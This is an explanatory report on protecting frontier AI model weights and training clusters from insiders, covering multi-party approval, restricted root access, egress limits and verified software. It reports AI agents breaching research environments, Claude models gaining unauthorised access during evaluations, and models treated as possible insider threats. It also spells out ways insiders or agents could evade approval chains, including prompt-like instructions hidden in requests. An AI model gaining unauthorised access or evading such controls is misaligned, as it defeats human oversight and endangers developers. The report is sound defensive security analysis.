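The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models or on the keys that protect them. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. In its notes on this control, NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair cannot easily conspire. Each developer decides which other actions need two people, so two companies could both comply even if only one requires two-person approval for changes to training data.

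A similar rule applies to the rooms that house the network. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and a SenL-5 employee must continuously escort anyone who is not SenL-5 staff, including a supplier's technician. In a large cluster where hardware fails daily, these rules could take up much of the custodians' time, or force the company to appoint more custodians than it would like.

For the supply chain, the authors want contracts to specify the security features of AI chips before their design is final. Developers would test a sample of chips on delivery, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and assign sensitivity levels to suppliers' development staff. They would hold outside data in a separate area until software had screened it for hidden attacks. The authors concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary.

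It is hard to tell how realistic this is. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head of security at Anthropic, but the authors warn that being listed does not mean endorsement. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says developers' best current practice does not reach SL5. It adds that, on the default path, developers seem unlikely to reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research, which is when the draft's authors think it will matter most.

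RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic but narrower in scope. It proposes SL5 data centers that only run finished models, and claims that developers could build them now with proven technology. The design depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Fixed software suits a finished model much better than a training run, so the proposal is of limited use for training clusters.

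Companies use vetting to decide who gets sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues propose that all staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, with verified interviews of the employee and referees added at SenL-4 and SenL-5. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a private employer can use only sources it may lawfully access, and cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5 without the government's help. The reporting of foreign contacts also depends on the honesty of the person it is meant to catch. Nationality is a poor substitute because it is weak evidence of an individual's loyalty, and US law generally forbids employers to reject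 people for their national origin, though companies may need an export licence before they show certain controlled technology to a foreign employee. Vetting is least effective against people whose motives change after they join, which is one reason to combine it with two-person rules.

### NIST's draft

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, whose four zones describe the layout of a cluster, is much less demanding. It has only two paragraphs on insiders, which list model theft, data poisoning, accidental leaks and sabotage as the main dangers and note that data centres often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them.

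The recommendations most relevant to insider threats come later in the draft. Guo and Tomlinson favour "zero trust", in which the system continuously checks every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. They recommend monitoring who uses which data and models, and how programs communicate, to detect unusual behaviour. They also mention limiting how fast data can enter or leave some high-security centres.

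The recommendation calls for a technical mechanism that requires final human approval for critical actions, but its example is the accidental release of a wrong or unapproved model. It does not require the approver to be someone other than the requester. This may be enough to prevent a mistake, but an insider acting on purpose could approve their own request. The recommendation would need that requirement to count as multi-party authorisation, and it would be easy to add.

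This text is an initial public draft, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. Private companies may use it voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines, so the finished guidance could well be more specific about insiders.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

The controls described so far mostly protect files and machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, deals with methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. An approval rule can stop an engineer from copying a file, but he will still know a training method that he had to learn for his job. He can take it to a competitor without triggering an alarm, or reveal part of it in conversation at a conference.

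These secrets are very valuable. The report cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate held, a competitor who acquired two years of a developer's methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt the 2024 method, listing 44 routes by which insights can leak and defining five insight levels that add to the protection of weights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and other risks outside computer security as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, whereas the scores for software attacks depend heavily on skill and money. The experts' view fits the cases at Google and OpenAI better than a model of elite hackers does.

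Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing a project so that few people know all of it. This limits what each person could leak. OpenAI's large shared code repository, as Reuters' sources described it, had roughly the opposite design. But research benefits from that openness. A researcher who cannot see a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it, and reviewers with a narrow view may miss a sabotaged result that depends on several teams' work.

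The first two insight levels are mostly good ordinary practice. The third adds formal classification of data and an insider threat programme, and the authors think an organisation could achieve it and still be recognisable as a company. At the top two levels, they envisage shielded facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these restrictions to disrupt work more than equivalent protection for weights would, because people, unlike weights, cannot be kept in one guarded place. They do not recommend a level, and they accept that a company might reasonably protect its methods much less strongly than its weights. That choice is easier to defend for minor improvements than for a method that would let a competitor catch up.

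### What the companies commit to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's security to the harm it could do. Its scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), is separate from RAND's despite the similar numbers. Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by employees, except where a state had targeted the company by compromising an insider. Version 2.2 of the policy removed "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to those systems. Eight days after the new version took effect, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

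The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill, so it would include an ordinary researcher who runs training jobs but not a gifted hacker in the sales department. The change therefore left the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights outside the standard. Commentators also disagree about how the standard applies to the staff of Anthropic's cloud providers. In the company's defence, a standard is of little use if it promises protection that nobody can deliver, and Anthropic still had a control on these employees. It announced at the time that access to the weights required authorisation from two people.

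Anthropic reversed the exclusion, at least on paper, in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets this version as requiring Anthropic's security to protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4, but it does not promise to follow this recommendation alone if other developers refuse. thezvi regards the whole document as a plan that the company can change at any time, not a set of commitments.

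The policy has changed again since then, but the changes that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists in August concern capability thresholds and the dates, redaction and review of risk reports. The policy therefore still appears to cover the most dangerous insiders, whom Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that its security is not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques. The article adds that no leading developer has reached the required level.

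Anthropic also treats its own models as possible insider threats. In its August report, the company examines the danger posed by a misaligned model in high-stakes work and lists model weight security, isolated environments and code change reviews among the measures that could block harm. By its own assessment, which is not independent, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Google DeepMind relies on RAND's scale more directly. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Insiders first appear in RAND's attacker classes at SL3, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could meet DeepMind's recommendation without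 any specific protection against the company's own employees. Google may well do more in practice.

For models with "High" capability, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists practices such as least privilege, continuous monitoring and independent audits, but it does not tie them to a RAND security level or distinguish between types of insider. It does not openly exclude any group of employees, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI claims to be safe from an administrator with root access or only from a careless researcher. This version does not yet specify a security standard for "Critical" capability, and in it OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified one. Anthropic's wording has attracted more criticism than OpenAI's, partly because it was specific enough for readers to notice what was missing.

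The best recent indication of the companies' security levels is second-hand. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

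Most coverage of the report focused on Chinese hackers, whom the two companies would need SL4 or SL5 to stop. But RAND also expects a developer to withstand a single dishonest employee once it reaches SL3. If the rating is right, neither company can be confident of that yet, more than two years after RAND judged that the most important measures could be achieved within a year. According to the Free Press Journal, Rosen thinks further progress would require the companies to isolate their systems and restrict what employees can access, which could slow model development.

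## Systems in use: restricted root access and multi-party approval

A company that restricts root access still has to let someone repair a broken machine. Companies usually keep administrators' rights switched off and grant them briefly, on request, after a colleague has agreed. Google has built such controls into the data centres that run its services, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they do something similar for model weights. The companies' accounts contain few measurements, but they are detailed enough to show how the approvals work and where an insider might get round them.

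### One request for root access

Suppose that one node (a single machine) in a training cluster keeps dropping out of a run, and automatic restarts have not fixed it. The engineer on duty wants root access to find out why. In a system built from the parts that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic describe, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer asks for root on that node for two hours. He confirms his identity with a physical security key, a small device that a thief with only his password would lack.
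2. He gives his reason by linking the request to the open fault ticket, and the system checks that the ticket exists and concerns this node.
3. The system looks up the policy for the node, which lists the people who may approve. It leaves out the engineer himself.
4. One of those people reads the request on her own computer and approves it with her own security key. If she refuses, or nobody answers, the engineer gets nothing.
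5. The system issues a credential that works only on this node and only for two hours.
6. While the engineer works, the node sends a record of his commands to a separate log server that he cannot edit.
7. The credential expires. If he needs more time he has to ask again, and somebody later compares the log with the ticket.

The ticket in step 2 matters because software can check it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends structured reasons, such as a bug or case number, to make such checks possible. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, for example, the software can confirm that the customer really opened the case. It could do much less with a free-text reason such as "debugging".

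The log in step 6 provides less security than it appears to. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many of the tools that record interactive sessions, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to audit. For instance, an engineer could run a script with a harmless name, and the log might show little more than that name.

The approver has also agreed to root access without knowing what the engineer will do with it. If the node's memory holds decrypted weights, two hours may be plenty of time to copy them. A careful policy would require removing the node from the training job and clearing its memory before the credential is issued, though some faults appear only while the job is running. Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of one specific command where possible, since the approver then knows much more precisely what she is authorising.

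### Actions that need approval

Asking for approval of everything would bring work to a halt, so a company has to choose. Barrett and colleagues suggest sorting access by the damage it could do. In their example, reading a company's ordinary internal data is low risk, whereas the power to change the underlying infrastructure is high risk whatever data it holds. For a training cluster, a reasonable list would include:

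- reading, copying or decrypting model weights
- root access, or any open command line, on a machine in the cluster
- shutting down a service or deleting its data
- merging code that configures the cluster
- changing the training data, graders or settings of a major run
- starting a very large job, or giving someone a model without its safety filters
- allowing the cluster to contact a new outside address, or raising an egress limit
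- switching off or deleting logs
- changing the approval rules, the list of approvers or the software that enforces them.

No company has publicly confirmed the whole list. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention weights, OpenAI mentions infrastructure code, and Google mentions commands that stop a service or touch its data. The other items are inferences from the harm insiders can do.

The final item protects all the others, because an engineer who can add a friend to the list of approvers does not need to deceive an honest approver. Barrett and colleagues expect the authorisation policy to be among a company's most security-sensitive configurations. At many companies the list of approvers is probably a group in the staff directory, and the people who maintain the directory may not realise that this group helps protect model weights.

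The machines that run the approval software need special protection too. *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2026, classes identity and access management as "foundational" services. These run on dedicated machines that don't run less critical programs, so an intruder who takes over an ordinary program cannot reach them from a neighbouring machine in the same pool.

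### Google's production systems

Google took direct access away from its engineers to guard against both accidents and sabotage. The conference slides *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) begin with an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users and mistypes the cluster's name. In the other scenario, a malicious engineer brings a service down deliberately. The same restrictions help in both cases, which probably made them easier to introduce, since most engineers have mistyped a command and few like being treated as suspects.

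Under Zero Touch Prod, every change to a production system must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit trail. Google estimates in its 2020 book that these rules could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it examined. It gives no comparable estimate for malicious acts, and one would be hard to produce.

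The book describes Google's Tool Proxy, a program that runs administrative commands on engineers' behalf. Engineers at Google do most administrative work by typing commands, some of which can stop a server, and the proxy let Google add controls without rewriting every tool. For example, to stop a job on Borg, Google's cluster management system, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the group of administrators. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy then waits for someone from a separate group of lead administrators to approve it before running it and returning the result. Except in an emergency, she cannot bypass the proxy, because the servers accept administrative commands only from it.

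Google acknowledges that proxies have drawbacks. They cost money to maintain, a mistake in their policies can give the wrong person access, and if one fails, engineers can't do the work that goes through it. An attacker might also try to take over the proxy. Google limits this risk by having the proxy act with the engineer's permissions rather than with powerful permissions of its own.

By 2026 Google had gone considerably further, with a suite of controls called No Persons, or NoPe. Engineers who maintain a service are no longer permanent members of the role that controls it, but are eligible to request temporary membership. They must give a reason and get another person's approval, and membership typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. Google says that such grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles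 and that each one triggers a manual audit. The audits are partly meant to identify which safe tool was missing, so that nobody needs the same access again.

Google took longer to remove command-line access. Its engineers once administered machines through SSH, a standard way to open a command line on a remote computer. Google first routed all SSH use through a central system that logged it and checked it for malicious behaviour. It judged this insufficient because detection comes after the event and a clever intruder can evade it. So it replaced routine uses of SSH with single-purpose tools, and sent less predictable commands through a proxy that checks each one. Only a few teams that work on low-level software still have unrestricted command lines, and they need a second person's approval. Most other staff have lost theirs, except on test machines.

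A training cluster could copy much of this. Restarting a node, draining it of work or fetching its error logs are predictable tasks that suit a narrow tool. Debugging a new training method is much less predictable, and a researcher may not know in advance which commands she will need.

Google says that most of its production services use the highest level of these controls and that it records the exceptions in a risk register. It does not say how many exceptions there are or how often approvers refuse a request. The paper covers production services in general, so it does not establish that the clusters where Google trains its Gemini models follow the same rules.

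### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI described its system, AccessManager, in a June 2024 post on research infrastructure. A policy for each resource determines who may approve access and how strict the process is. More than one party must approve access to storage that contains model weights, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. Merging code into the branch from which OpenAI deploys its infrastructure also needs multi-party approval.

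Employees who do not know which permission they need tend to request a broad one and often keep it. To prevent this, OpenAI also had AccessManager use GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles when someone searched for a resource, and left the decision to humans. This is a sensible use of a model because a bad suggestion does little harm if people check it. OpenAI also writes that research sometimes requires exceptions to its controls, with other safeguards to compensate, but it does not say how many exceptions it allows.

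OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is newer than the 2024 post, still lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logging. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so the company has more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. Neither document mentions approval for changes to training data or graders, which would matter more to a saboteur than the weights.

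Anthropic's initial, much broader proposal, *Frontier Model Security* (2023), called for two-party control over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical environments. Anyone who needed access would have to request it from a coworker for a limited time and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies without a large firm's resources could do this, and said it was already putting two-party controls in place.

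Two years later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a working version for model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Approval at the time of the request is better than a standing list approved months earlier, because the second person can ask why the access is needed that day.

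The 2025 description is narrower than the 2023 proposal, although Anthropic may have covered more systems than it described. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, it required extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on every change. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some bypasses still existed. The ASL-3 standard at the time did not cover theft by insiders who could request access to the weights, the people whose requests the system handled. Anthropic did not claim to stop them, although two-party control probably made theft harder for them.

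The company's later plans rely more on monitoring how people use their access. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of October 2026, aims for "eyes on everything" by January 2027, meaning central records of all critical AI development activity. AI models would search these records for worrying behaviour by human insiders and other AI models. Searching these records could catch an engineer who obtained approval properly and then misused it. The roadmap also has a separate goal, by July 2027, to harden internal systems broadly against attempts to compromise weights or training.

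### Short lists and second approvers

Two-person rules are much older than AI. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs, and a launch requires two officers to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Under the rule for handling the weapons, each person is also expected to understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor in that role, copied a large number of secret documents. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced the rule and soon afterwards a plan to cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not reduced the number of people with administrator access nearly as much as it had intended.

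An invented example gives a rough idea of which of Alexander's two measures helps more, a second approver or a shorter list of people with access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of everyone else. Among *n* people, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.995^*n*. The chance that at least two are corrupt is that figure minus the chance of exactly one, which is *n* × 0.005 × 0.995^(*n*−1).

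| People with access | At least one corrupt (enough if one person can act alone) | At least two corrupt (enough if two must agree) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |

If 200 people can each act alone, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is corrupt. Requiring a second approver reduces the risk to 26 per cent, the chance that the list contains at least two corrupt people. Cutting the list to 20 people instead reduces it to 9.5 per cent, and doing both reduces it to below half a per cent. Adding a second approver divides the risk by about 21 on the short list, compared with about 2.4 on the long one.

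This ranking depends on the invented rate of 0.5 per cent. If the rate were 0.05 per cent, adding a second approver to the list of 200 would leave a risk of about 0.47 per cent, while cutting the list to 20 without a second approver would leave about 1 per cent, so adding the approver would reduce the risk more. Nobody knows the real rate for AI companies. The two measures work well together, so a company that can use both does not need to know which is better.

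Separating the people who make requests from the people who approve them also helps, as in Google's example of administrators and lead administrators. If 25 people have access and any of them can approve another's request, the chance of a corrupt pair is about 0.69 per cent. If 20 of them can only make requests and the other five can only approve them, a corrupt pair must include one person from each group, and the chance falls to about 0.24 per cent. However, the five approvers will be busier and easier for an outsider to identify.

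The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that people become corrupt independently of one another. A foreign agency that has recruited one administrator will look for a second, and the first can tell it who approves his requests and who needs money. If a lone corrupt person on the list of 20 finds an accomplice one time in five, the risk rises from 0.45 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. Having the system pick the approver at random would help, because an accomplice among the other 19 would get any given request only about one time in 19. Random choice works less well at night, when perhaps two people are awake to answer.

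Honest approvers can also weaken this protection by approving requests without checking them. If an approver on the list of 20 accepts a bad request half the time, the overall risk rises to about 5 per cent, roughly halfway between the risk with ideal approvers and the risk with no approver. An insider can also keep asking different colleagues. If each colleague has a 10 per cent chance of being careless, an insider who can try ten of them has about a 65 per cent chance of finding one who accepts. A refusal should therefore go to the security team as well as the requester.

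Some approvers will notice that a request is odd and approve it anyway. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who does not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. They write that the system "is of little value" if nobody can comfortably say no. Making refusal comfortable is hardest when the request comes from a chief executive, because almost everyone who could refuse works for them.

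### Emergency access

If an approval system fails, for example after a faulty update, it may reject every request, including those from the people who could repair it. Companies therefore keep emergency access, known as break-glass access, that skips the normal process.

Barrett and colleagues would restrict the emergency access mechanism to the team responsible for keeping services running, and would allow its use only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security. They would monitor every use closely and test the mechanism regularly so that faults are found before an emergency.

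Google's 2026 paper describes a stricter policy than the book does. Google now requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its foundational services, except in the rare case of a lockout, when one person can still act alone. It generates the keys for this exception through a separate process that leaves an audit trail, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs complete transcripts whenever someone uses them.

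In training clusters, the greater danger may be that break-glass access becomes routine. Rollbacks and hardware failures are common in a run as large as the K2 Team's. If engineers need break-glass access for each one, they will soon use it without thinking, and reviewers will stop reading the alerts. Barrett and colleagues treat frequent use as a sign that the normal tools are missing something. A cluster operator could build a narrow tool for rollbacks and another for restarting nodes.

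An insider who can crash the approval service could also create an emergency, and so have a plausible reason to use the key that bypasses the service. Keeping the emergency key in a safe that takes two people to open would largely prevent this, but it would also slow the response.

At Google, the engineer's own team usually reviews break-glass events, sometimes at a weekly meeting. Barrett and colleagues explain that teammates have enough context to notice when a colleague keeps opening something he does not need. A central security team looks for patterns across several teams and can set tripwires that few people know about. A weekly review works better against sabotage than against theft, because a team that discovers tampering within days may be able to return to a clean checkpoint but cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights.

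### One person behind two accounts

Requiring approval from two accounts is weaker than requiring it from two people. Engineers often have several accounts, such as ordinary, administrator and test accounts. If the system compares only account names, an engineer can make a request from one account and approve it from another. The engineer may also be able to approve it from a colleague's account, by resetting the colleague's password or using their unlocked laptop.

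A multi-party approval system has to link each account to a person and reject any approval the requester gives from another account. Physical security keys help if the company hands them out in person and records who has which. Registering a new key is then a sensitive action too, because an administrator who can register keys can create a fake second approver.

Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. The Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 had taken over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, so one intruder may well control more than one employee's account. Barrett and colleagues add that everyone in an approval chain usually works on the same type of company computer. An attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several, and then both make a request and approve it.

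Google considered giving staff two separate workstations but found this expensive and hard to sustain. The chapter instead recommends "three-factor authorization" for very risky operations. The service receiving such a request requires a signed confirmation from the requester's phone, which the company has locked down more tightly than a desktop computer. The phone displays the computer's request, so malware on the computer can no longer act unseen. This does not stop a dishonest requester, who can confirm their own request. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with approval by another person, which they think provides a very strong defence for little extra effort.

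### AI agents as requesters and approvers

An AI agent that repairs nodes or adjusts training jobs also needs access. It can request access through the same steps as an engineer and receive a narrow credential that expires. The person who assigned the agent's task should not approve its requests, because the two are effectively one party. Otherwise, an engineer could have his agent request something improper and then approve the request himself.

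An approval rule restrains an agent only if the agent has no other way in, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found other ways in. OpenAI has since redesigned its networks so that breaking into a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. As in two-party control between people, two separate things have to fail before any harm follows.

If OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the company now also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A tired engineer who does not understand the alert is therefore supposed to stop the run, while a tired approver may be tempted to accept a request without understanding it.

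It is harder to decide whether an agent may count as the second party. Agents have advantages as reviewers. They can read every line of a long change at any hour, and they need not worry about annoying a manager. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI's models search for excessive permissions and handle almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

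The main objection is that agents are not independent. Two copies of the same model have the same weights and probably the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on the other. The second party helped in the arithmetic above because two people are rarely corrupt at the same time, but a second copy adds almost nothing if it nearly always shares the first copy's flaws. A different company's model would be more independent, though not completely, since developers train on much of the same text.

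A dishonest requester could also hide instructions to an agent in the justification it reads. Whoever administers the agent could control the approval by changing its settings. Barrett and colleagues count the threat of discipline among the benefits of multi-party approval, but that threat has no obvious equivalent for a model.

It seems reasonable to let an agent reject a request or pass it to a human, but not to let it provide the approval that a sensitive action requires. That way, agents add scrutiny without replacing human approvers. For minor actions, such as restarting a node that holds no weights, an agent's approval is probably good enough and would leave human approvers more time for sensitive requests.

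### Egress limits as a backstop

All of these rules can fail together if two people conspire or an agent escapes. An egress limit still works then because it relies on the size of the weights rather than anyone's honesty. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), copying them out of the cluster at 100 megabits per second takes about 1.9 days, so a thief could do it over a weekend. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

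A thief could cut the 185 days to about 46 by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. The thief might also find several routes out, each with its own limit, so the cap has to apply to the whole cluster. A slow transfer helps the defender only if somebody is watching, because a steady flow of data that looks like ordinary logging could continue for months.

The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. The K2 Team copied its finished checkpoints to a commercial storage service, which would be impossible at 1 megabit per second. A company that does the same needs a faster channel for approved transfers, and that channel becomes the obvious target. It should probably allow transfers to only one destination, and changing that destination should require a second person's approval.

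Anthropic called its own egress controls "preliminary" in May 2025. It hoped eventually to limit the rate of outgoing data so tightly that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its system. It said the work had already improved its ability to detect attacks by forcing it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems. OpenAI's 2024 post describes a restriction on where data can go, under which the research environment blocks all outgoing traffic except to addresses on an approved list. The two approaches complement each other, because a rate limit still slows a thief who controls an approved address, while the list can block files small enough to leave quickly despite the limit.

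Restricted root access and multi-party approval protect only the environment where they are enabled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models had reached the internet because an environment run by another company was misconfigured.

The strictest way to limit egress is to disconnect the network entirely. In 2025 Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks, but by May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. In October its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolation soon. Anthropic had mostly tested how much isolation would slow people down, and had not focused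 on the physical security that such a network would also need.

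## Systems in use: verified software

An engineer who cannot log in to any machine in a cluster can still control all of them if he can change the code they run. A training job needs permission to read the weights and write checkpoints, and every line of its code runs with that permission. The K2 Team used a scheduled program to back up its checkpoints. If a company with secret weights did the same, an insider who changed the destination address could have every checkpoint sent to himself. He would not need to request root access, so requiring approval for such requests would not stop him.

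Verified software should close this route, because the cluster would not run his altered program until someone else had reviewed the code.

### From a changed line to a running job

The insider's new address would have to pass through code review, a build, a signature and a check at launch. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from source code to use. Its *Threats & mitigations* lists ways to attack most of these four steps.

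In code review, another engineer reads the changes to the code and approves them or sends them back. To get malicious code past review, an insider needs an accomplice, a careless reviewer, a colleague's account or a gap in the rules. In an example from SLSA, a company exempts documentation from review and defines it as any file whose name ends in ".md", so an attacker submits a malicious program called help.md. Getting past review is easier for an administrator of the code repository, who can switch the review rule off.

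A build system then fetches the approved code and turns it into a program, on a machine the engineer should not be able to access. He might ask it to build from his own copy of the repository, or add a build option that changes what the program does. An uncompromised build system would record both, so these attacks work only if nobody checks the record against the expected values. Access to the build machine itself is more dangerous. Some platforms let on-call engineers log in to fix problems, and one of them could alter a build while it runs. The record would then list the approved source code even though the program contained something else.

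The build system then writes the provenance, a record of the source code and build options it used, along with a hash of the finished program (a short fingerprint that changes if the program does). It signs this record with a secret key. If the key is on the machine that runs the engineer's build steps, a malicious engineer can write a step that reads the key and uses it to sign any record. A separate control system should therefore hold the key and write the record.

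Finally, the cluster checks the program and its provenance against a policy before starting the job. An insider who can edit the policy can add his own repository to the accepted sources, and his program would then pass even though every other step works as designed. Policy changes therefore need a second person's approval.

Attackers have used several of these openings outside AI. In one example SLSA cites, a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap added code that redirected money to himself. SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught it. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers planted a tool in the build platform that inserted malicious code during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it.

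The chain still depends on the few people who administer the repository, the build platform and the policy, but a company can watch them much more closely than it can watch every engineer who writes code.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google built such a chain for its own services, which run on its cluster manager, Borg. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, each of which packages a program with the other files it needs. That is too many to check by hand. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the automatic check and presents it mainly as a defence against insiders.

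Every service on Borg must have a policy. By default it sets three conditions:

- Google can trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a set place in Google's repository, which generally means that someone other than the author has reviewed it.
- Any settings supplied at launch have gone through the same process.

The third condition would stop an insider who launches the code with a different destination address without changing the code. Changing the policy is a code change that needs review. Services that handle no sensitive data may have looser policies, and a few have the check turned off.

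The policy is attached to the identity under which a job runs. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy before issuing a cryptographic certificate. The job needs this certificate to prove its identity to other services and access their data. The check applies even if the person launching the job is authorised to launch it.

Because the rule is set for each identity, the same program can run under a strict rule with one identity and a looser rule with another. An AI developer could let researchers run unreviewed code under an identity that cannot read the most valuable weights, and accept only reviewed code under the identity that can.

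A company can also run this kind of check in audit or dry-run mode, which logs jobs that break the policy but still lets them start. Google began that way to avoid disrupting its services. Lees and Chuvakin report that staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them, and Google now usually enforces policies on new projects after only a brief trial. Enforcement matters even more against theft, because stolen weights cannot be recovered by logging the violation.

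Google also checks jobs after they start, comparing them with the latest version of their policies at least once a day. This finds jobs that have become outdated or that someone started in an emergency. The system alerts the service's owners but does not stop the job. An insider could copy a model the size of the K2 Team's largest in under two hours on a fast connection, so the copying could finish before the next check. The owner who receives the alert could also be the insider. Google describes comparing jobs with policy but does not mention inspecting memory, so the daily check would probably miss an administrator with root access who altered a program after it had started.

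In an emergency, a developer can skip the launch check by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system logs a snapshot of the code and notifies the service's owners and Google's central security team. Notifying the security team is valuable because it has no stake in the service. Google mentions no second approver for this override, so the logging and notices deter misuse more than they prevent it.

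Google attributes much of its success to habits it already had. Most teams shared one repository, one build system and one way of launching jobs, and routinely reviewed each other's code. The shared repository gave Google a single place to enforce review. OpenAI's large shared repository drew complaints because it let staff read about projects that were not theirs. A shared repository can therefore help prevent sabotage but make theft easier, unless the company restricts read access separately from write access.

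Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works, because Google does not say how many services have exceptions or whether the check has ever stopped an insider. SLSA cites the system as a case study, but this is not independent support, because Google put the system's main ideas into SLSA.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA now has two sets of levels, called tracks. The *Build* track covers how a program is made, and the *Source* track covers how its code changes. SLSA (2025) added the Source track in version 1.2, released in November.

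| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists, but is trivial to forge | A version control system stores the code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the record | The system keeps a lasting history of who changed what |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
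| 4 | (No such level) | Two trusted people must agree to every change on protected branches |

A branch is a separate line of development within a repository, and a company chooses which of its branches to protect.

SLSA's Build level 2 is meant to deter employees who could lose their jobs, because faking a record at that level takes a deliberate act. Build level 3 is the first that should prevent an insider from tampering during the build. Neither level requires code review, so a company could truthfully claim Build level 3 for a program that only its author has read. Readers therefore can't infer much about protection against insiders from a claim of "SLSA level 3" unless it names the track.

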